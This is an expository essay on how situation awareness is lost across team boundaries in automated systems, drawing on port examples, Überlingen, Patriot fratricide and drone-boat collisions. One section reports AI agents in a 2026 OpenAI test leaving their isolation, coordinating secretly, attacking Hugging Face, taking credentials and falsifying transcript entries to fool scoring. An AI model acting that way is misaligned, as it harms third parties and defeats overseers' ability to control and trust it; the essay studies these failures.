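These figures illustrate the argument and don't estimate how real ports perform. In one direction, the chance of noticing a fact falls by 22%, and so does the chance that it reaches the other team. If safe action requires facts from both teams, the loss compounds and the chance of having both falls by 40%.

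Adding teams increases the number of boundaries, because n teams form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Two teams form one pair, four form six and ten form 45. Suppose a crane crew and a coastal traffic service join the two teams in our port. If every pair had to exchange one fact in each direction, the probability that all the exchanges succeed would be 0.53⁶, or about 2%.

Most pairs of teams in a port have little to tell each other. The crane crew, for example, needs to know when the ship will berth, but it can get that from the harbour operator and may never speak to the remote operator.

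The teams could also send everything through a coordinator, so that four teams would need only four links. But each fact would have to pass through five steps instead of three, because the coordinator must also understand it and pass it on. If each step still succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of success drops from 73% to 59%. Endsley and Jones describe how military forces traditionally coordinated their teams through a central command. The situation might have changed by the time the command had gathered information and briefed everyone on the plan. In the Gulf War, producing a new plan for air operations every 72 hours was a considerable achievement.

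### When failures aren't independent

The calculations so far treat the steps as independent, but fog, a network fault or a rush of arrivals can affect both operators at once. Suppose each fact crosses 85% of the time in clear weather but only 25% of the time in fog, and one ship in five arrives in fog. On average, a fact still crosses 73% of the time:

| Result | If failures are independent | If fog affects both directions |
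|---|---|---|
| Both facts cross | 53% | 59% |
| Only one crosses | 39% | 28% |
| Neither crosses | 7% | 13% |

The common cause makes complete success and complete failure both more likely. The port is therefore safer than the simple calculation suggests if one missing fact is enough to cause a collision, but more dangerous if a collision happens only when both operators lack the facts they need. About 86% of the complete failures happen in fog, when the operators also have the most trouble noticing their mistakes.

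A direct data link can make the harbour operator less dependent on her colleague. Suppose the ship's computer sends its mode straight to the harbour operator's screen. The link works 99% of the time, and she looks at the right part of the screen 70% of the time, so the fact reaches her this way with probability 0.69. The remote operator, whose chance of noticing is still only 70%, gets the fact to her with probability 0.63. If these two routes fail independently, at least one works with probability

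1 − (0.31 × 0.37) ≈ 0.89.

The harbour operator still understands the fact only 90% of the time, which lowers the total to about 80%. This is better than the original 73%, from before automation made the remote operator less likely to notice.

If dirt on a ship's visibility sensor makes it read four miles instead of one, a data link gives both operators the same wrong figure, so neither can correct the other. Adding more data can also make things worse. Endsley and Jones warn that teams either ignore information they don't need or get distracted from their own work by sorting through it.

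### Different words, missing reasons and unclear authority

A message that arrives promptly can still mislead if the receiving team interprets it differently from the sender. Endsley and Jones report that "engage" means one thing in the US Navy and another in the US Air Force, so each can misread what the other is doing. They also describe a 1996 study of aircraft maintenance in which teams interpreted the same information differently because they had different mental models.

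The maintenance teams often told one another what they had decided but not why. If the remote operator slows her ship to six knots because of fog but reports only the new speed, the harbour operator may assume that the ship is early and send the tugs later, when they may need to be sent sooner. The maintenance teams also seldom reported back on how a decision had turned out, so the people who made it couldn't learn from the result.

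Different displays can also cause trouble. In *A comparison of shared and distributed situation awareness in teams*, Kitchin and Baber (2016) had teams look for a "rogue" vehicle in road traffic. Teams whose members each had a different view were less accurate than teams whose members all saw the same information in the same format. As an alternative to identical screens, Endsley and Jones suggest drawing on common data but letting each team change the viewpoint and filter out what it doesn't need.

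Delay makes accurate information wrong. A ship travelling at 12 knots covers about 370 metres a minute. If the harbour operator reads a position report two minutes late, the ship is about 740 metres past the reported position. She can correct for this if she knows how old the report is and the ship hasn't turned.

It may also be unclear who is allowed to act. The shipping company wants its ship to arrive on time, while the port wants to keep the channel clear. If both operators are allowed to slow the ship near the line, each may wait for the other to do it. Endsley and Jones expect power struggles when teams have slightly different goals, and say that teams tend not to tell one another when their plans change. Better awareness might reveal a dispute over authority sooner, but it wouldn't resolve it.

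### Teams formed at short notice

Suppose two of the port's tugs break down and it hires replacements from another company for the afternoon. The hired tugs' operator may never have worked with the port before and may be ashore somewhere else. The port and the operator now form an ad hoc team, which is a team brought together for a limited time to deal with a particular problem. The National Academies list several reasons why members of such teams find it hard to stay aware. They often have different training and vocabulary, join and leave at different times, and don't know who is in charge. They may not have worked together long enough to know what their colleagues can do. In military operations, some may lack the security clearance to see information that others have.

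In *An Investigation of Technology-Mediated Ad Hoc Team Operations*, Strater, Cuevas and colleagues examined whether better technology helped participants in a large American military exercise. They analysed data from 60 participants over three two-week sessions, each with more advanced tools than the last. Twice a day the researchers blanked the participants' screens and asked them about the situation, much as in SAGAT.

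Participants' awareness scores fell from session to session, mainly because they did worse on questions about comprehension (level 2). Expert observers, however, thought awareness had improved. Strater and colleagues suggest that participants had lost the motivation to answer the harder questions. The questions also had to suit everyone from planners to medical staff, so many of them may have been irrelevant to the person answering. The study had no comparison group that kept the old tools, so it can't show that the technology lowered awareness.

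Participants in the exercise worked in teams, and most belonged to at least two. Strater and colleagues analysed them all as a single team for simplicity, so the results can't show whether information was lost within teams or between them.

### Machines that react to each other

Operators might know their own machines well and still fail to predict how those machines will interact. Suppose the ship's computer treats an approaching tug as traffic and turns away from it. The tug's computer turns to follow, and the ship turns further. If each computer takes two seconds to respond to the other, the vessels can go through five rounds of this in the 20 seconds the operators need to work out over the radio what is happening.

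Neither machine has failed. The remote operator knows that her ship avoids other vessels, and the harbour operator knows that the tug closes in on its ship. To predict the turn, one of them has to combine these facts before the vessels meet. This strengthens premise 3, since predicting each machine as if the other would hold its course isn't enough.

The National Academies call for research on how people and AI systems can share awareness when they work on different timescales. They also accept that in some fast operations a person can't be expected to step in before an error happens, though the person may still be able to switch the automation off or change how it behaves. In the port, an operator could stop the tugs well short of the ship until the remote operator has turned off the ship's avoidance of them. The operators wouldn't have to keep up with the interaction as it happens, though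 they would have to understand it in advance.

### Experiments with two dispatch centres

A multiteam system is a group of teams that depend on one another and share a common goal. Endsley and Jones describe studies by the psychologist Rodney Wellens in which fire-and-rescue teams and police-and-towing teams responded to simulated emergencies. People communicated mostly within their own team. They usually contacted the other team to ask for help or report progress, and seldom to discuss strategy. Under time pressure, they concentrated on their own displays and neglected information from the other team, which was associated with lower awareness and worse performance.

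One of Wellens's experiments resembles our port because each team consisted of a person and a machine. The experiment, reported in *Assessing Multi-Person and Person-Machine Distributed Decision Making* (Wellens, 1990), paired 50 police dispatchers with 50 fire dispatchers in a simulated city. At each centre, an automated system sent vehicles to emergencies, and the dispatcher could overrule it. Only the police dispatcher had the itinerary of a visiting senator, and disasters followed the senator around the city. A fire dispatcher who knew the route could send fire engines ahead.

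Ten pairs communicated by typing, ten by voice, ten by two-way television and ten sitting side by side, while another ten couldn't communicate. Half the police dispatchers who typed passed on the itinerary, compared with 90% of those who used voice, all of those who used television and 80% of those who sat beside their partner.

Afterwards, Wellens asked the dispatchers whether they had noticed a connection between the senator's movements and the emergencies. Fire dispatchers with voice or television noticed it only slightly more often than those without communication. Police dispatchers, who had the itinerary in front of them, noticed it less often as communication became richer, from none to television. The pairs' performance didn't differ significantly between conditions.

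In the television condition, every police dispatcher passed the information on, so the fire dispatchers who missed the connection must have failed at a later step. Wellens thinks that communicating also took time the police dispatchers could have used to work out the connection themselves. This is another reason to drop the assumption that the steps are independent, because making one step more reliable can make another less reliable.

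Endsley and Jones, apparently describing the same experiment, suggest that working with automation made the senders less aware. But the senders had the same automation in every condition, so automation alone can't explain why their awareness fell as the channel improved. Each condition had only ten pairs, so part of the pattern may also be due to chance.

In a second experiment, 36 people worked as fire dispatchers while software did the police dispatcher's job. The software warned them by text, through an animated talking head, or not at all. Participants performed better with either kind of warning than with none, but the warnings made no significant difference for the half who had an extra screen showing the software's own map. They could probably see for themselves what was coming. This suggests that a direct view of another team's machine can replace some of the messages about it, although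 with only 18 people in that group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the warnings.

More contact between teams doesn't always improve performance. In *Coordinated Action in Multiteam Systems* (2012), Davison and colleagues studied 233 systems, each made up of three specialised six-person teams. Performance could suffer when ordinary members coordinated across team boundaries. Coordination by leaders and by people assigned to link the teams helped only when it centred on the team whose work was most critical to the task. The study was about coordination and performance, so it doesn't show who was aware of what.

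### Remote ships and drone traffic

Nofi's *Defining and Measuring Shared Situational Awareness*, a 2000 report for the US military's research agency, found little evidence about how working in separate places affects shared awareness. The question matters more now that people can run ships from shore. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* covers 51 publications from 2010 to 2025, including some from comparable fields such as nuclear power. It calls for longer studies and tests of remedies in real operations.

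The review also describes a way to measure one step in our arithmetic, by counting how much critical information people successfully pass to their teammates. People who passed on more tended to have better awareness and more successful missions, though skilled people may be better at all three. Counting messages alone wouldn't be enough, because a teammate also has to take in the information and use it.

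In *Improving Human Autonomy Teaming Efficacy Through a Voice Communication Interface*, Bogg (2021) ran three simulator experiments on traffic control, the last on drone traffic. A person worked with a software agent that could speak. The voice improved people's performance and decisions, and made them more willing to accept the agent's recommendations. When the agent also gave its reasons, people were less likely to trust it too much. This fits the complaint about maintenance teams that announced decisions without explaining them.

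But people's SAGAT scores were unusually low and largely contradicted the improvement in their decisions. Bogg takes this as a reason to question SAGAT and the theory behind it. People may instead have made good decisions by following good advice, without understanding the traffic any better. The experiments also paired one person with one agent, so no information had to cross a boundary between teams.

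None of these studies measures the compounding. Wellens's first experiment comes closest, but it varied the communication channel and kept the automation the same. To test the argument, researchers would have to automate one team's work to different degrees and measure how aware the other team is of the first team's machine. They could give half the pairs of teams a direct data link. If the argument is right, more automation in the first team should lower awareness in the second, and the link should reduce the loss. If the second team's awareness doesn't change, its members may be catching the first team's errors or getting the information elsewhere.

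### Why aircraft cross sectors safely

Air traffic control seems to contradict the argument. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, and a long flight may pass through dozens of them. At each boundary, one controller hands responsibility for the aircraft to another, who may be in a different building or country. Controllers do this many thousands of times a day, almost always without incident. If each handover depended on facts that had a 0.73 probability of being passed on, controllers would constantly lose track of aircraft.

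A typical radar handover works like this:

1. Some minutes before the aircraft reaches the boundary, the first controller offers it to the next one through the computer.
2. The aircraft's label flashes on the next controller's screen.
3. The next controller accepts the aircraft, or refuses it if the sector is too busy.
4. The first controller tells the pilot to change radio frequency.
5. The pilot calls the next controller and reports the aircraft's altitude.

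Both controllers can see the aircraft on radar and have its flight plan, so the second doesn't depend on the first to describe it. That weakens premise 2. Standing agreements between control centres often fix the route and altitude at which aircraft cross, so the second controller needs to hear only about exceptions. That weakens premise 3. Controllers also have similar training and use standard phrases, so a word like "engage" is less likely to cause confusion.

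The procedure also makes many failures visible. If the next controller doesn't notice the offer, the label keeps flashing and the first controller can see that nobody has accepted it. If the pilot misses the instruction to change frequency, the next controller doesn't get the expected call. Our calculation for the port allowed only one attempt. With three attempts, a step that fails one time in ten will fail every time only once in a thousand, provided that people notice each failure, have time to try again and don't keep failing for the same reason.

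Responsibility is also clear, because international rules don't allow one control unit to transfer an aircraft to another without the second unit's consent. Until the receiving controller accepts the aircraft, the first controller must keep it out of the next sector, if necessary by making it circle. Controllers usually have enough time and space to do this, since they commonly keep aircraft at the same altitude at least five nautical miles apart.

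The safety record doesn't prove that controllers always know everything they need to. They may often miss a fact without consequences, because the distance between aircraft gives them time to recover. Pilots on board can also question an instruction or report a problem. Controllers mostly give instructions themselves, instead of supervising computers that choose and change their own plans.

Our port could copy much of this. The ship could stop at the line unless the harbour operator accepts it, and both operators could see its mode and planned route. The space between aircraft would be harder to copy, because a tug has to touch the ship. The ship also has nobody on board to tell the harbour operator that something is wrong.

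## Four failures at a boundary

Accidents can show what happens at a boundary when the crews, machines and consequences are real, but some are better documented than others. German investigators published a full report on a 2002 mid-air collision. British and American inquiries examined two friendly-fire incidents from 2003, but part of their work is secret. Public knowledge of a 2025 collision between two uncrewed boats comes mostly from one news agency, and OpenAI is the main source on what its own staff knew when its software agents attacked another company in 2026.

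### Überlingen, 2002: climb or descend

Late in the evening of 1 July 2002, controllers in Munich handed a Tupolev airliner over to the control centre in Zurich. The Tupolev was carrying 60 passengers from Moscow to Barcelona at 36,000 feet. About twenty seconds before its crew first called Zurich, a Boeing cargo aircraft reached the same altitude with Zurich's permission. The handover went smoothly, but the two aircraft were on crossing paths. A little over five minutes later they collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

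Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that warns a crew about nearby aircraft and gives instructions to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. The units on the two aircraft exchange signals so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend. Controllers are supposed to keep aircraft apart, and TCAS gives instructions only if they fail. The boundary lay between these two functions, and for the last 36 seconds the Tupolev's crew was getting instructions from both the controller and TCAS.

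BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs those seconds from the flight recorders and radio recordings:

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 54 | The Tupolev's commander notes that his display shows the other aircraft at the same altitude |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
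| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both crews start to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot says that TCAS wants them to climb. The instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, then says that the other aircraft is to their right. It is to their left |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending because of TCAS |
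| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's crew perceived the danger early (level 1). They had been discussing an aircraft on their left for more than a minute and a half before TCAS gave its first warning. Their navigator also predicted that it would pass beneath them (level 3), which was a good reason not to descend. The copilot twice pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but he was sitting behind the commander and had no official duties on the flight. The instructor, who was in command, obeyed the controller. A crew that understood how the two TCAS units coordinate could have worked out that the Boeing was probably descending too, but nobody is recorded as saying so.

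The Boeing's crew followed TCAS correctly. They could see the other aircraft and had good reason to expect it to climb. Both crews were on the same radio frequency, so the Boeing's pilots may have heard the controller telling the Tupolev's crew to descend, but BFU's account of the flight includes no remark from them about it.

In Zurich, one controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. The Boeing and the Tupolev had been at the same altitude for about five minutes before he acted. He then expected the Boeing to stay level and the Tupolev to pass safely below it. That would have been reasonable if the Boeing hadn't had TCAS. His screen didn't show the TCAS instructions either crew was receiving, and when the Boeing's crew reported their descent, he was already dealing with a late arrival at another airport.

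A computer warned controllers in Karlsruhe of the conflict about two minutes before the collision, and they repeatedly tried to phone Zurich. But maintenance had taken Zurich's main telephone lines out of service, and the backup didn't work properly. The same night's work had also removed the visual conflict warning from the Zurich controller's screen, and nobody had made clear to him that it would.

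Lost awareness explains part of the controller's delay, but BFU also blamed his employer, Skyguide, for tolerating single-person night shifts for years. A second controller might have noticed the conflict even if the first was no more alert. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Skyguide accepted that it hadn't been running its controller training and safety management properly.

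Loss of situation awareness is a weaker explanation for what the Tupolev's crew did. They knew they had two contradictory instructions and had to decide which to obey. BFU found that the international rules on TCAS, and the manuals that airlines and manufacturers based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The danger was already known from January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided over Japan after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was telling them to climb.

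In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation rules, made explicit in its procedures that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew report that they are following TCAS, the controller must not try to change their flight path until they say the conflict is over. Engineers later changed the software so that TCAS would more reliably reverse its advice when one crew did the opposite. The EU required this version on existing airliners by December 2015.

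The rule helps even when awareness is poor, because a crew who know nothing about the other aircraft can still obey TCAS, and the other crew can rely on them to do so. But crews have to follow the rule under pressure. A summary of a Swiss investigation, which Squawk7777 (2013) copied to a pilots' forum, describes a near-collision close to Bern in 2011. One crew followed TCAS at first, then switched to the controller's instructions. The aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

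### Patriot, 2003: a battery on its own

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computers track and classify objects in the sky and can launch missiles at them. On 23 March 2003, in the first week of the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot.

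One boundary in the Tornado case lay between the battery and the rest of the coalition's air defences. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and its crew depended on a radio link through another battery. People elsewhere in the coalition knew that friendly aircraft were returning along that route, but the battery's crew didn't have access to that information.

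The Patriot battery's crew saw an object descending towards them (level 1). It was a Tornado, and it didn't answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed without its own crew knowing. Patriot's computer wrongly classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew accepted the classification (level 2). They therefore reasonably expected it to hit them (level 3), and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

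A Patriot control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The icons don't show operators how strong the evidence is. In this case, the British board thought the classification criteria were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was likely to have. It also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited, since the aircraft's flight path was about to change.

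The F/A-18 incident involved a different error. In *Army of None* (2018), the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre writes that the battery's computer reported an incoming ballistic missile when there was none. The false track probably came from interference between the battery's radar and another Patriot radar nearby. To prepare, the commander ordered the crew to change the launchers from "standby" to "ready". But the system was set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles, so it launched two interceptors as soon as the launchers were ready, and they homed in on the F/A-18.

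If this account is right, the commander made something like a mode error, because the order would have been harmless in a different mode. There was also a boundary between the two batteries. Each radar could have been working as designed while their combined signals produced a false missile track, and neither crew could have discovered this by checking its own equipment.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the war. Its full report is classified, but it released a summary. SpaceNews reported that the task force concluded Patriot had been given too much autonomy and its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. It also criticised the identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot's data with that from other sensors.

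Training is another possible cause. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), for 12 years Patriot officers had trained mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". If so, a better data link might have given the crew that shot down the Tornado a fuller picture that they weren't well prepared to interpret.

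These explanations are compatible. Either a working identification signal or a connection that gave the battery a full air picture might have saved the Tornado on its own. The hindsight objection to "loss of situation awareness" doesn't apply to the missing communications equipment, because the battery lacked it whether or not anyone was shot down. It is harder to show what the battery's crew would have done with the equipment in one minute.

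On 24 March, the day after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery without hurting anyone. The pilot had apparently mistaken the battery's radar for an enemy's.

### Drone boats, 2025: two firms and a stalled boat

In July 2025 the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat ran into its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. One boat came from Saronic and the other from its rival BlackSea Technologies. Reuters revealed the collision a month later, using videos and interviews with a dozen people familiar with the programme. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a grey boat adrift and a black boat approaching it at high speed.

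One boundary was between the boats' makers, and there may have been another between each boat and the software that controlled it. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025), which summarises the Reuters story, mentions human error, communication failures, and a need for better coordination between the boats' onboard systems and external software. Reuters also reported that the Pentagon had paused an autonomy software contract with a third company, L3Harris, though the pause doesn't establish that the software caused this collision.

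Somebody knew that the first boat had stalled, because officials were trying to fix it. Almost everything else about awareness is unknown. The Navy doesn't appear to have published an investigation, and the public accounts don't establish who was supervising the second boat, what that person could see, or how long the first boat had been drifting. At least three explanations fit the known facts:

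- The second boat's operator didn't know that the first had stalled. This would be a loss of awareness at the boundary between the two teams.
- The operator knew, but couldn't stop the boat in time or had no working link to it.
- Nobody was expected to watch for such a thing, because the boats were supposed to avoid each other.

In the second case, a better display would have made no difference. In the third, the failure would lie mainly in the boat's sensors and software, or in the test plan. The logs from both boats and a recording of the radio traffic would probably show which case applies, but until someone releases them, the collision is poor evidence for any theory of awareness. It does show that a stationary boat can be a hazard to other people's machines, even though those responsible for the boat may see stopping as the safest kind of failure.

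Reuters described another accident a few weeks earlier, in which the captain of a support boat was thrown into the water while towing an autonomous BlackSea boat that suddenly accelerated. The captain's safety depended on knowing what the boat under tow was about to do, much as a tug crew's safety depends on knowing what our cargo ship is about to do.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: two halves of an incident

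In July 2026, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its AI models could break into computer systems. It gave the test to tens of thousands of software agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. From 11 to 13 July, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI set out who noticed what in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published that August:

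| Date | What people noticed | What they did or concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the later response in July didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
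| 5 July | Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Responders began stopping the tests, but saw no connection with Hugging Face |
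| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had stored | The two companies compared evidence and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident |

The people at OpenAI had plenty of level 1 information, but it was spread among different teams. The main failure seems to have been at level 2. In June, responders saw supposedly isolated agents communicating and apparently treated it as a contained problem with one test. In July, the rebuilt service no longer contained the message board, so the most visible symptom disappeared before the leaders of the response had understood it. OpenAI then failed at level 3 as well. It restarted the tests without expecting the agents to do the same thing again, and they had a new message board by the following day.

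At the boundary between the companies, contact wasn't enough for either to understand what had happened. On 17 July OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in touch, but OpenAI was asking as a possible victim. Hugging Face had evidence of an intruder but didn't know that it was OpenAI's, and OpenAI didn't know that the intruder had broken in anywhere. Three days later, OpenAI found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face reported that it had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

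The agents knew more about the attack than anyone supervising them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

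Yet the agents wrongly believed that their test would check how they had obtained their answers. They shared information very effectively, including this belief, and none of them corrected it. Many of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the check worked, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the agents' efforts did nothing to improve their scores.

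The volume of activity hid much of this from people. Wijk and colleagues had six days to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated most of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although only in small tests meant to fool the automated scoring. OpenAI says the attempts it observed didn't affect the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

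OpenAI lists several other causes. The agents' training had sometimes rewarded them for taking improper shortcuts. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898. The company had also switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, and its research systems had security flaws. These causes help explain why the agents attacked, but nobody stopped them sooner partly because of poor awareness.

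Even that second claim is uncertain. The responders on 27 June may have failed to understand what they were seeing, or they may have understood it fairly well and judged the risk acceptable, which would be a bad decision rather than a loss of awareness. OpenAI's later summary doesn't show which it was. Asking the responders a SAGAT-style question that day, such as what the agents were likely to do next, might have distinguished the two.

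Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early alerts as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. To judge how clear the signs were at the time, an outsider would need to know how many similar alerts had been harmless. No independent investigator has examined this, because the investigation by Wijk and colleagues didn't cover OpenAI's response.

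OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but the company improved the system after learning what to look for, so the same incident isn't a fair test of it. Alerts also help only if staff act on them, and the test had already continued after one reached staff in June.

### Where the missing fact was

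In each case, somebody or something seems to have held a fact that could have helped on the other side of the boundary:

| Case | The missing fact | Who had it | Who needed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | TCAS had told the Boeing to descend | The Boeing's crew | The controller and the Tupolev's crew |
| Patriot and the Tornado | The approaching object was a friendly aircraft | Others in the coalition | The battery's crew |
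| Drone boats | The first boat had stalled | The officials trying to fix it | Whoever, or whatever, controlled the second boat |
| OpenAI | Its agents were communicating and getting out of their test environment | Some of OpenAI's staff, from late May | The leaders of its July response, and later Hugging Face |

The four failures look similar partly because of hindsight, and their causes differ. Radio reports came too late at Überlingen, the Patriot battery lacked equipment, and OpenAI's staff had the means to tell one another but didn't all see why it mattered. Nobody outside the programme knows the cause in the case of the boats.

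Of the four cases, OpenAI's best fits the argument that losses of awareness compound across a boundary. Its staff didn't know what their own agents were doing, so they couldn't warn Hugging Face. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew understood their own aircraft, but the information was lost on the way to the people who needed it. None of the four shows that a less automated system would have kept people better informed, because none includes a comparison with one.

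We also can't tell from accidents how often boundaries fail. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, the two friendly-fire incidents made up 18% of Patriot's eleven engagements in the Iraq war. But the Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties, or roughly one aircraft lost per 20,000 flights. Patriot looks reckless by the first measure, which indicates how far to trust a decision to fire, and very reliable by the second, which indicates how much danger the system posed to a typical flight. Neither measure counts the times a battery's crew lacked a vital fact and no harm came of it.

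Suppose that our port handles 10,000 arrivals and has four collisions, and that in all four the harbour operator lacked a fact she needed. If she lacked such a fact in only 100 arrivals, lacking one would be a strong warning sign, because every collision came from that 1%. But if she lacked one in 9,900 arrivals, we would expect to find a missing fact in all four collisions even if it had nothing to do with them. An investigator who studies only the collisions can't tell which of these is the case.

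Near misses such as the one at Bern help a little, because they reveal boundary failures that killed nobody. But people notice and report near misses because something went visibly wrong, which is much the same reason they investigate accidents. To learn how often a fact fails to cross the boundary, someone would have to check what both sides knew during a random sample of ordinary arrivals, including the many in which the ship berthed on time.

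## What preserves awareness, and at what cost

The Patriot crew lacked a fact that better equipment would have given them, while OpenAI's staff had the fact they needed but didn't see why it mattered. Remedies differ similarly, with some giving operators more information and others giving them more to do. Another strategy instead accepts that operators will often be unaware and tries to make that harmless.

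### Showing the machine's reasoning

Transparency means displaying a machine's aims, reasoning, expected outcomes and uncertainty to its operator. The best-known guide is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues developed for the US Army in 2014. Its three levels, which *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* sets out, mirror the three levels of situation awareness:

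| SAT level | What the display adds | What our ship's operator might see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current actions and plans | Turning to starboard to pass behind the ferry |
| 2 | Reasoning | Slowing down would leave a smaller gap |
| 3 | Projected outcomes | Will pass 0.6 miles behind the ferry and reach the line four minutes late, if the ferry holds its course |

In a key test of the model, participants directed several kinds of uncrewed vehicle through 24 missions. A software agent recommended two plans for each mission, but it was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016) reports that participants performed better as the display added levels, with no increase in workload or response time. They also trusted the agent more, which is not clearly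 a benefit when the agent is wrong at that rate.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) measured separately how often people accepted correct advice and how often they rejected wrong advice. In the experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions with an aid that was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the display also showed the aid's calculations and projected results. With this information, the students accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster and reported less workload. But they did not reject more of the wrong advice, even though the display contained the evidence against it. For example, if the aid had not accounted for rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from its calculations.

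Suppose an operator receives 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right and 25 are wrong. Without the extra display, she accepts 80% of the right ones and rejects 60% of the wrong ones, so she makes 60 + 15 = 75 good decisions. With the display, she accepts 88% of the right ones and makes 66 + 15 = 81 good decisions, but she still accepts the same ten wrong recommendations. If rejecting a right recommendation delays the ship by a few minutes and accepting a wrong one can sink it, the six additional good decisions hardly make the ship safer.

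Showing students how confident the aid was did not improve their overall accuracy. About half of them also saw whether it was "highly" confident (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60% of the time). They agreed with it less often when it was less confident, so they caught more of its errors but also rejected more of its good advice. In related experiments, *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* found no gain in accuracy from telling people whose trust was misplaced to slow down and check, and Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found none from letting people choose how much the display revealed (*Adaptable Automation Transparency*).

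The 2024 experiment didn't measure awareness. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, Koen van de Merwe's dissertation, reviews 17 experiments and finds a general trend towards better awareness and performance without extra workload, though results varied with the task and the display design. His own tests, on systems that help ships avoid collisions, found effects on awareness and performance but not on workload. Other researchers pooled ten studies of transparency but couldn't conclude that it improves performance on average.

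Avetisyan and colleagues showed 340 online participants videos of an automated car doing something puzzling, such as stopping abruptly. They froze each video and asked questions, as in SAGAT, but participants never had to take control. Those who received explanations scored higher than those who didn't, but it made no significant difference whether the explanation covered only what the car had detected or also what this meant and what might follow. Explanations that added the meaning increased workload. The explanations may also have given away some answers, since someone who has just read that the car detected a running pedestrian hardly needs to look at the road to report one.

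### Keeping the choice with the operator

Designers can also leave the choice of action to the operator, while the computer gathers and analyses information and carries out the chosen action. The experiments on degree of automation suggest that people recover better from failures when they have been choosing for themselves, though there is little direct evidence that they are more aware. This arrangement needn't harm routine performance. Kaber and Endsley's students cleared the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer did the rest.

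A weaker version lets the machine recommend an action but makes the person think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who used an AI aid to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the aid's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. People relied on wrong suggestions less with these designs than when the aid simply explained its suggestions. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a company that lets its customers choose the design may end up with a less safe one.

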